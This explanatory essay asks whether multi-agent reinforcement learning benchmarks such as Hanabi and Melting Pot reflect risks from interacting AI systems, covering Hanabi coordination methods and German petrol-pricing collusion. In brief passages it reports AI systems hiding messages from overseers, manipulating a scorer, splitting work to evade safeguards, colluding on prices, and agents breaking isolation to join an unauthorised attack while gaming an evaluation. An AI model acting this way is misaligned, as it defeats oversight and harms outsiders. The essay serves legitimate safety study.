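# Do multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks resemble the risks from interacting advanced AI systems?

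## What are the benchmarks, and in what senses could they be relevant?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent is usually a neural network that controls a game character, a robot or a vehicle. Much of the field's work uses a few standard problems, or benchmarks, which newcomers also learn on: the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy, combat in the video game StarCraft II, a family of small simulated worlds called sequential social dilemmas, and the test suite Melting Pot.

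AI systems built on large language models have begun to work alongside one another, and they could fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or cooperate in ways that hurt everyone else. MARL seems like natural preparation for studying these risks because it is the part of machine learning that deals with multiple agents, but how good it is depends on what its benchmarks contain and what "relevant" means.

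### Learning when others are learning too

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed into an action. The agent learns by adjusting its policy so that the return, which is the total reward over time, goes up on average. Observations are often partial, as in Hanabi, where players cannot see their own cards, so the agent may need to remember earlier observations to act well.

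When two or more agents learn at once, each agent's environment includes the others, so it changes as they learn. MARL researchers call this non-stationarity. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes how one agent's improvement changes the distribution of the other agents' experience. For example, if my opponent at rock-paper-scissors favours rock, I learn to play paper, but once the opponent learns to respond with scissors, paper becomes my worst choice. Non-stationarity matters because the standard guarantees for single-agent methods, such as the proof that the Q-learning algorithm converges on the best policy, assume that the environment's rules stay fixed.

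### Three types of game

How bad this gets depends on whether the agents want the same thing. In a common-interest game all players receive the same reward. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a very small example, in which two strangers each pull a lever and earn something only if they pull the same one. Cut down to three levers, the payoff to both players is:

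| | Lever A | Lever B | Lever C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lever A** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lever B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Lever C** | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The original has ten levers, and the players get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the other gives 0.9. The players have no reason to work against each other, but they can still fail to coordinate. Nothing distinguishes the nine better levers, so two strangers who both aim for 1 match only one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. They would do far better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

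In a zero-sum game the players' rewards are exactly opposed. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual example (the row player's reward comes first):

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that in a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy has a worst-case guarantee that holds against any opponent. The famous successes of game-playing AI in chess, Go and two-player poker were in games of this type. The lever game has no such guarantee, because how well a policy does there depends on whether it matches the partner's.

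A mixed-motive game is one in which rewards are partly shared and partly opposed. The Coin Game, which Du and colleagues list among the common test environments, puts two agents on a grid where coins of two colours appear. Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but a coin of the other agent's colour also costs that other agent 2. Suppose one coin of each colour appears, and each agent has an even chance at any coin both go for. The expected rewards are then:

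| | Take own colour only | Take every coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Take own colour only** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Take every coin** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent earns half a point more by grabbing everything than by showing restraint, whatever the other agent does. But if both grab, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get if both showed restraint. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if they all do. Not all mixed-motive games are social dilemmas. In a bargaining problem, for example, the agents all prefer some agreement to none but disagree about which one.

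### The Dec-POMDP, self-play and cross-play

Most theory for common-interest games uses one model with an unlovely name, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team with a single shared reward whose members each see only part of the situation. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook he revised in September 2026, writes it as a tuple, which without the optional time limit is

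$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the set of agents, $S$ the set of states the world can be in, and $A_i$ the set of actions open to agent $i$. $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward for the whole team, $O_i$ the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ the probability of each combination of observations. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent's policy $\pi_i$ maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action, and the team looks for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

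$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big]$$

Cooperation can be hard even among agents that have identical goals, because each must act on its own history while the result depends on what all of them do. Amato calculates that for four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, over ten steps, the number of joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Real methods never search all of these policies, but the figure gives some idea of the difficulty.

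The formula contains only one $R$, so a Dec-POMDP cannot represent a conflict of interest. To represent one, researchers give each agent its own reward function $R_i$, which makes the model a partially observable Markov game.

Two ways of scoring a trained team recur throughout the literature. Self-play means that agents play with the partners they trained with, and the self-play score is simply $J(\pi)$. Cross-play means that they play with agents from a separate training run. For two teams of two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score by swapping one member each way and averaging:

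$$XP(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\big)$$

The superscript gives a player's seat, and the subscript gives the team it comes from. A large gap between the self-play and cross-play averages means the agents depend on arbitrary conventions they formed in training. In the ten-lever game, a self-play pair settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1. If separate runs settle on one of those nine at random, the expected cross-play score is 0.11.

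Zero-shot coordination aims to close that gap. It means cooperating well with a partner never met in training, without agreeing on conventions first. As *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the rules, designers may agree on a learning rule beforehand, but each must then implement it and train independently. In practice, researchers have mostly rerun the same program with a different random seed, which is a rather weak stand-in for two companies building two products. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut matters by varying the details of the code. Agents from different implementations scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same implementation, which is no meaningful difference. However, the test covered only one learning rule in one game, and all parties had still agreed on the rule.

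### The five benchmarks

In Hanabi, two to five players try to build five coloured stacks of cards, each in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards but their own, and hints are scarce. The game is pure common-interest because all players share one score, which is one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, or zero if the team makes three mistakes.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge gives each agent control of one soldier in a small battle against units that the computer controls. The usual score is the share of battles won. Although they fight an enemy, the learning agents all receive the same reward. *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a revised version of the benchmark, formalises the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

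Sequential social dilemmas are mixed-motive games that extend a payoff table like the Coin Game's over many steps, so that cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single choice. In Clean-up, agents earn reward by picking apples, which stop growing unless some agent spends time cleaning a river. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only where others are left nearby. Researchers report the group's total reward, often with measures of equality and sustainability, but Du and colleagues found little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness.

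Melting Pot collects many such worlds, called substrates. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, let agents train in a substrate without limit, then test them there with a "background population" of agents they did not encounter in training. The main score is the average return of the agents under test. The suite includes games of all three types, many of them mixed-motive.

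In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them simultaneously, and they can break their promises. To win outright, a player must control more than half of the map's 34 supply centres. The game is mixed-motive in the sense that the players are rivals overall, because only one can win outright, but any two can gain together at the expense of a third.

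### What shared benchmarks do to a field

Researchers adopt common benchmarks because, if two groups test their algorithms on different games, nobody can tell whose is better. Leibo and colleagues blamed slow progress in MARL on the lack of an accepted test set. They wanted the field to follow the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which image-recognition researchers long competed.

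The drawback is that people get good at what the benchmark scores. Amato cites an analysis of 75 papers on cooperative MARL. Most evaluated their method on a single environment, and a third reported no measure of uncertainty. A student trained on that literature learns to build learning algorithms, run large experiments and raise a team's return, but may hear much less about agents with interests of their own. For brevity, Amato's textbook leaves out self-interested agents, coordination with unfamiliar partners and coordination with humans. That is a fair choice for an introduction to cooperative methods, but the omitted topics are close to the risks that people worry about.

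The benchmarks also affect what kind of agent the student gets used to. In the classic benchmark experiment, an agent starts with no training and learns everything it can do from one environment and its reward. Leibo and colleagues do not even give agents the rules of the game, so the agents have to discover them by exploring. A language-model agent has already learned from a vast body of human text before it plays. In the most common set-up that Amato describes, someone puts the state of the game into writing, adds the rules and the legal moves, and asks the model to choose, and the model does no learning in the game. Some recent work also trains language models together by MARL, treating the prompt as the observation and a complete written response as one action. The formalism can therefore cover these agents, though they bring a great deal of knowledge about games, people and promises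 that they did not learn from the game's reward.

### Three senses of relevance

People who disagree about whether these benchmarks matter for advanced AI often seem to be arguing about different claims. The first, problem resemblance, is that the benchmark has the same structure as the risk. The second, result transfer, is that findings on the benchmark also hold for advanced AI systems. The third, skill transfer, is that researchers learn skills on the benchmark that are useful for work on the risk.

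Amato writes that, to the best of his knowledge, the risks from many interacting AI systems have not been formulated in terms of MARL, except for failure to coordinate on a shared goal, which is a core problem of the field. This seems a little too modest, since a sequential social dilemma is, on its face, a MARL formulation of agents working at cross purposes. But a similar structure doesn't guarantee similar results. In the lever game, Hu and colleagues deliberately leave the levers unlabeled, so that strangers have no shared cue for choosing one. Two language models that have read much the same text might well both pull the lever marked "1", or the one on the far left. The problem would be the same, but the finding about self-play agents could still fail to carry over.

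Researchers' skills can transfer even if a benchmark resembles no risk from advanced AI and nothing they learn about winning it applies to language models. For example, a doctoral student working on StarCraft combat might wonder whether the soldiers are coordinating based on what each has seen, and train a second team without memory to find out. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison across 37 scenarios from several popular benchmarks, including StarCraft-style battles. Memory was necessary for a high return in only 43% of them. In the others, a good score was no evidence of the kind of reasoning from past observations that the Dec-POMDP framing suggests.

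A researcher who has been misled this way knows to remove an ability and check whether the score falls. That check works just as well on a test that is said to show language-model agents cooperating. But the researcher might have learned the same lesson faster by working on language-model agents from the start, and anyone arguing that the skills transfer has to address that possibility.

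## What can go wrong when advanced AI systems interact?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest catalogue of these risks. Some of its authors also worked on the benchmarks. Joel Leibo led the work on Melting Pot, and Jakob Foerster co-wrote the paper that proposed Hanabi as a challenge for AI. This overlap may partly explain any close fit between the catalogue's categories and the field's games.

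The catalogue leaves out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system. That excludes alignment, the problem of making a system act on the values and preferences of the person it works for. But Hammond and colleagues argue that solving alignment would not be enough, because two agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still conflict if the users' interests diverge.

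### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The catalogue has three failure modes, which depend on what the agents want and on whether the rest of us want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite shared goals, as when the two strangers in the lever game pull different levers. People rarely share goals completely, but a company can give several AI agents working on one task exactly the same goal.

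Hammond and colleagues tested this on a simulated road. They trained one copy of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3.5 on American driving conventions, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which cars pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, while copies without this training failed in only two. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the pair failed because they followed sensible rules that were incompatible with each other, not because they lacked intelligence.

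Conflict is failure to cooperate because goals differ. The catalogue defines it broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive game where at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits, overfished lakes, and negotiations that collapse when a deal would have suited everyone. An AI assistant might, for example, reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. That is convenient for one user, but if every assistant did it, the booking system would stop working. In GovSim, a 2024 experiment in which groups of language models managed a shared lake, pasture or pollution limit, even the best models avoided collapse in only 54% of runs.

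Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents involved but is bad for others. People who collude usually do so secretly and break a law or rule, but it is hard to say whether a trading program intends anything, and existing law may not cover what it does. Collusion would also defeat several proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe, because they rely on one AI system to check another. Researchers have already shown language models hiding messages from an overseer.

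### How well supported are the seven risk factors?

The three failure modes describe outcomes. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can lead to any of these outcomes. They say the list is not exhaustive and the factors overlap. The evidence for the factors is uneven, and only two are supported mainly by events outside a laboratory.

One of those two is destabilising dynamics, in which agents that adapt to one another get into feedback loops. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. High-frequency trading programs were very active in this "flash crash". Later studies concluded that the programs did not cause it but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. The crash is therefore weaker evidence about AI than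 it first appears, and the programs were also simple by today's standards.

The other is commitment and trust. Agents that cannot bind themselves to a promise may miss deals that would benefit everyone, but the ability to do so also lets them make credible threats. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. The system was real, but the disaster people fear from it, a launch by mistake, is still hypothetical. The catalogue also cites an American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both crew. The operators had a minute to override it and chose to trust it. This seems to be mostly a case of people relying on one machine, so it fits awkwardly in a catalogue of multi-agent risks.

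Four more factors rest mainly on experiments:

- Information asymmetries arise when some agents know things that others do not. In one simulated market, a trading agent that learned by reinforcement to maximise its profit found out how to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled the other traders about market conditions.
- Network effects are changes in a whole group's behaviour that come from how its members are connected. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles over and over in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, though nobody had tried to introduce errors.
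- Selection pressures are the forces in training and in the market that favour some traits over others. In a 2024 experiment, groups of agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and successful strategies passed to the next one. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, those built on GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and those built on Google's Gemini were often below 60%. All three models have since been replaced, so the ranking means little now. The more lasting point is that models of similar ability ended up with quite different habits.
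- Multi-agent security covers attacks and weaknesses that appear only when there are several agents. In another 2024 study, single models produced insecure code on request less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

The last factor is emergent agency, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has, just as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build. For example, moderation bots on a social network might each only filter content or increase engagement, but together shift users' political views. The case for this factor rests on argument. Hammond and colleagues call this part of their work necessarily speculative, and it is the only factor without its own case study.

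In *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of its catalogue, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. The best-documented exception concerns petrol prices.

### Petrol prices in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. The authorities were worried about high prices and tacit collusion, and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest station. But the data also let each station watch its rivals continuously. In 2017, software that uses such data to set prices automatically became widely available in Germany.

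Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the effects of pricing software at petrol stations. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a short article with the same title, describe how the software works. A program first trains on past prices, costs and sales. It then sets a price and adjusts it based on how much petrol the station sells. Many such programs use reinforcement learning, and the vendors report that most customers let them run without human intervention.

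The first of the researchers' three problems was that nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought the software, so they had to infer it from behaviour. For each station, they found the week of the most abrupt change in each of four measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to the oil price, and how strongly it responded to the weather. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was arriving. This evidence is indirect and depends on the choice of measures. An earlier version of the study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three measures and classed about 30% of stations as adopters.

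Another difficulty was that adopters may have differed from other stations to begin with. A good manager might buy the software and also earn more for unrelated reasons. Clark and Ershov therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters. Headquarters can make adoption cheaper through training or subsidies, but its decision should not depend on who manages any one station. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Using it, Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15%.

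That still leaves the possibility that the software simply predicts demand or costs better. If that were the whole story, a station with no local competitor should gain as much as any other. But Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only for stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted, and Clark and Ershov put the increase there at almost 40% compared with markets where none did. (The catalogue of risks quotes lower figures, 9% and 28%, which come from a 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors.)

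The stations' behaviour also changed in a revealing way. Once both stations in a two-station market had adopted, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. To see why that keeps prices up, suppose two stations each earn €100 an hour while both charge a high price. A station that undercuts earns €180 an hour until its rival reacts, and after that both earn €60 an hour for the rest of the day. If the rival takes $t$ hours to react, undercutting earns

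$$180t + 60(24 - t)$$

over the day, compared with €2,400 for leaving the price alone. Undercutting therefore pays only if the rival takes more than eight hours to notice and respond. A program that responds within minutes removes the reason to try.

The software could have learned all this without being told. Each program pursued profit for its own station, and Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. We would expect such a delay if the programs had to learn that undercutting doesn't pay. Simulations support the idea that programs can learn this. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) repeats an influential experiment in which simple reinforcement learners set prices against one another, and confirms that they reach profit gains of 70–90%, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is what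 a monopolist would earn. That experiment is a very basic form of MARL, although it isn't one of the field's standard benchmarks.

Whether to call this collusion depends on whether collusion requires an agreement. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as algorithms learning to avoid competition without explicit instruction. The German case also fits the catalogue's definition, which depends on whether the cooperation is wanted, because the stations gain together at drivers' expense. Competition law has mostly focused on communication between firms, so Clark and Ershov conclude that a station which adopts the software on its own initiative would not break the law in most countries. In a Brazilian case, by contrast, people were thinking about the problem before the software set any prices. Oliveira Neto (2026), in *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?*,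 describes an investigation of Aprix, a company whose brochure for its petrol-pricing software introduced customers to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, and discussed price wars.

The German results have a serious rival explanation. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that fast automated pricing can support high prices without the usual collusive strategies of reward and punishment. This could account for the immediate price matching, though the one-year delay seems to fit learning better. It is also unclear whether rival stations were using the same product. If they were, their prices might move together because, as *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out, algorithms with shared components can produce correlated prices without any agreement. In the German study, the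 researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms. The rise in margins is well supported, while the claim that the programs learned to collude is a good inference from how and when margins rose.

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an unauthorised attack on another AI company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This was unwanted cooperation among similar agents, and nobody had set them the goal of working together. The pricing programs in the petrol case, by contrast, had a direct incentive to keep prices high because their owners wanted higher margins.

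### Six questions for comparing a benchmark with a risk

These cases differ from one another in ways that a label such as "multi-agent" hides. Six questions bring out the differences, and the same questions can be put to a benchmark. For the petrol stations, the answers are:

| Question | German petrol stations |
|---|---|
| Whose goals are shared or opposed? | Stations compete for customers but all gain from high prices; drivers want low ones |
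| Who trained the agents? | Commercial vendors; whether rivals use the same product is unknown |
| How open-ended are actions and messages? | Each program only sets prices, and it sends no messages |
| Can the agents harm outsiders? | Yes, drivers pay more |
| What do the agents already know? | Data on prices, costs, sales and local conditions |
| Can the agents make binding commitments? | Not formally, but automatic price matching works like a standing threat |

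The agents' goals determine which of the three failures is possible, and also affect what happens as AI improves. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except when there is no time to communicate. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because the agents' goals conflict with what everyone else wants, and more capable agents are better at pursuing their goals. Evidence that smarter agents cooperate more would therefore be reassuring for agents on a rescue team, but worrying for agents that set petrol prices, since they could cooperate to keep prices high.

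It matters who trained the agents, because agents with a common origin tend to share conventions. In the driving experiment, two copies of the same model worked together well until separate training gave them different rules. But similarity can also help agents collude, and one flaw may affect all of them at once. Hammond and colleagues expect many future agents to run on a small number of underlying models, which would make such shared failures more likely. In the petrol market, Clark and Ershov want the authorities to take a census of pricing software, partly to find out whether the higher margins come from stations that use the same algorithm or different ones.

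A pricing program can only change a number, so Clark and Ershov can suggest that regulators run each program through simulated price cuts before its release and flag any program that punishes the cuts. Such a test is much harder to design for agents that write messages and computer code, since nobody can list in advance everything they might do. Open-ended messages also give agents more ways to coordinate, including ways that a human reader would not notice. A result from a game with a handful of legal moves may therefore be weak evidence about agents that can invent new ones.

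The question about outsiders is easy to miss, because the usual way of scoring a game leaves them out. Suppose a researcher measures how well $n$ agents cooperate by adding up their returns $J_i$. To count everyone affected, the researcher would also have to add the welfare $U_k$ of each outsider $k$:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i + \sum_{k} U_k$$

In the example of the two stations, the agents jointly earn €200 an hour when they keep prices high and €120 when they compete. Anyone who looked only at the first sum would conclude that the stations had learned to cooperate. The harm to drivers appears only in the second sum, which has no terms in a game without outsiders. Such a game can show agents learning to cooperate, but not whether they are colluding.

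What agents already know affects how far a test can be trusted. Hammond and colleagues asked a small language model, which had been exposed to documents about manipulating other models, to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, but never when told that the scorer was human. An agent trained from scratch in a simulated world has no concept of a test, but a language model may well have one. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents in the OpenAI incident were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation. If agents can recognise a test, good behaviour in it is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

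Finally, binding commitments can help agents cooperate, but they can also make extortion more effective. In a social dilemma, two agents that could bind themselves to a joint promise of restraint would have no reason to fear being exploited. But a ransomware victim is also more likely to pay if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data. Software could in principle make commitments that people cannot, because one program might read another's code to check what it will do, though Hammond and colleagues knew of no practical use of this in 2025. A benchmark that gives its agents no way to bind themselves may therefore underestimate both how well agents could cooperate and how effectively they could extort each other.

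## Does Hanabi resemble AI systems coordinating with unfamiliar partners?

Researchers have used Hanabi more than any other game to study zero-shot coordination, so it is the obvious place to look for lessons about AI agents working with unfamiliar partners. Because its players always share one score, miscoordination is the only failure it can show.

### Reading a hint

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card that doesn't come next in its colour's stack. To give a hint, a player names a colour or number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand, such as "these two are blue". Hints must be true, and each uses one of eight shared tokens, which the team can regain by discarding. Players may not discuss the cards in any other way.

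Suppose nobody has played a blue card yet, and your partner tells you that your leftmost card is blue. It could be any blue card, and only a blue 1 is playable. But your partner can see the card and has few hints to spend, so they are probably mentioning it now because you can play it. Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a benchmark largely because it calls for this sort of reasoning about what other players believe and intend.

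The inference is only safe if your partner thinks about hints the way you do. A different partner might have pointed out the same card to stop you from discarding it. Serious players therefore learn shared conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection, the H-group conventions, which players on hanab.live combine and adapt.

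A pair of players could also agree on a code that ignores the cards' colours. A hint names one of five colours or five numbers, so there are ten possible hints. In a two-player game each player holds five cards, so there are also ten simple instructions, to play or discard any one of the five. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign one instruction to each hint. A hint has to match at least one card, so a player couldn't always give the instruction they wanted. Any of these codes would work about as well as the others, but two players using different ones would soon lose their three lives.

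### How self-play produces private codes

Agents that train together can develop such a code without anyone designing it. Early in training, their moves are nearly random. If an agent happens to succeed a few times by playing its leftmost card after the hint "blue", training makes that response more likely. The agent giving hints then does better by using "blue" whenever the leftmost card is playable, which strengthens the response further. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this example of a convention. In another training run, "blue" might mean something else.

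In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with a leading method of the time, using four network designs and three random seeds for each, and had every pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. To find out why, the researchers tabulated how often each action followed each hint. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

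The size of the gap between self-play and cross-play depended heavily on details of training, so the score of 2.52 makes the problem look more uniform than it was. Also training the agent to predict whether each of its cards was playable raised its cross-play score to 17.65, with no other remedy. One strong self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random seed. The effect of training details became important again five years later.

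### Other-Play and off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, starts from the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi these are the rearrangements of the five colours, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 5! = 120 of them. Self-play looks for the joint policy that scores best with its own training partner. Other-Play looks for the one that scores best when the partner's labels have been shuffled:

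$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, $\phi$ is one of them picked at random, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after the relabelling.

The ten-lever game shows what this does. Its symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1 and leave the 0.9 lever where it is. If both players' policy is to pull the first lever, self-play gives it a perfect score of 1. Under Other-Play the partner's choice lands on each of the nine levers equally often, so the two policies compare as follows:

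$$J_{OP}(\text{first lever}) = \tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 \approx 0.11, \qquad J_{OP}(\text{0.9 lever}) = 0.9$$

Other-Play therefore picks the 0.9 lever, which is the one lever that successful self-play training would never choose.

For Hanabi, the training program randomly recolours the cards for each agent at the start of every game, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. A code that depends on "blue" then fails during training, so the agents don't learn it. The cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the researchers also used the card-prediction task.

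Other-Play doesn't eliminate every private code. One of the agents trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt this code, because it treats them all alike. Other-Play also needs someone to supply the symmetries, and *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding them for a new problem is computationally hard.

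Off-belief learning, introduced in 2021, doesn't need a list of symmetries. Roughly, the agent interprets all past moves as though its partner had chosen them at random. If the partner hints "blue", the agent learns only that the card is blue, so a code can't develop. Researchers then repeat the training in levels, with each new agent interpreting past moves as though its partner had used the previous level's policy. Agents at these later levels can again make useful inferences, such as "my partner pointed to that card because I can play it", but they build them from the literal meaning of hints instead of from conventions that arose by accident in training.

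### Do the agents work with people?

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. The Other-Play games averaged 15.75 points and the self-play games 9.15. Teams lost all three lives in 45% of the Other-Play games and 85% of the self-play games. This is encouraging for such a simple change, but the test was small and teams with the Other-Play agent still failed nearly half the time.

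*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports later live games in which two agents that used records of human play both scored higher than human experts when partnered with a range of strangers. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did better when paired with other experts, although there were few games in each group. People who have practised a convention together can evidently struggle with outsiders too.

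Live games are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial stand-ins for people. They trained neural networks to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Imitation alone produced agents that went badly wrong in unfamiliar positions, so the researchers improved them with reinforcement learning while penalising them for drifting away from the human style. Anyone who enters the challenge gets 1,000 games with the stand-ins and a small set of human games to learn from. The two-player results include:

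| Agent playing with the human stand-ins | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-ins themselves | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to partner an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions explained | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-belief learning used no human data but came first among the entrants, even though the stand-ins had learned from players with elaborate conventions. Hints that a partner can take literally seem to be a good starting point with almost anyone. Other-Play's mean is far below its median because many of its games ended with a score of zero.

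DeepSeek-R1, a language model now long out of date, played only 100 games and scored zero in at least half of them. But with three players it had the highest score of any entrant, 14.62, though Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player off-belief agent to test. All these scores come from games with stand-ins that imitate one website's community, and the researchers leave games between the stand-ins and real people to future work.

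### One training setting closed most of the gap

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (late 2025) that a standard learning algorithm could train agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, a task for which researchers had been designing special methods. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its probability across the available actions. Many algorithms add a small reward for entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to keep agents exploring. The researchers raised that coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 and, after training, had the agents always take their most likely action.

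In two-player Hanabi, cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores barely changed (24.51 to 24.48). Forkel and colleagues' own off-belief agents scored 24.30 in cross-play. With five players and a coefficient of 0.08, the average score rose from 0.32 to 21.27. A private code helps only if both agents follow it closely, which they can't rely on each other to do when both must keep acting slightly randomly. For an idealised version of the algorithm, Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough coefficient, training reaches the same policy from any starting point.

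A toy game shows where high-entropy training stops working. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or quit for a reward of 1. Bob gains the pair 10 points for naming the animal correctly and loses 10 for getting it wrong, or he can quit for 1. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are both perfect codes, but a pair that mixes them scores −10. Showing the animal earns 10 − 3 = 7 with any sensible partner, and agents trained with high entropy learn to do it. If showing the animal takes away 8 points instead of 3, it is still the best safe choice, at 2 points. But Alice learns to quit for 1, because Bob acts too randomly during training for the clue to be worth losing 8 points.

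Special methods for zero-shot coordination had looked necessary partly because researchers compared them with a standard algorithm in a setting that did not suit it. Hanabi also has little value left as a test of zero-shot coordination, at least between agents that differ only in their random seed.

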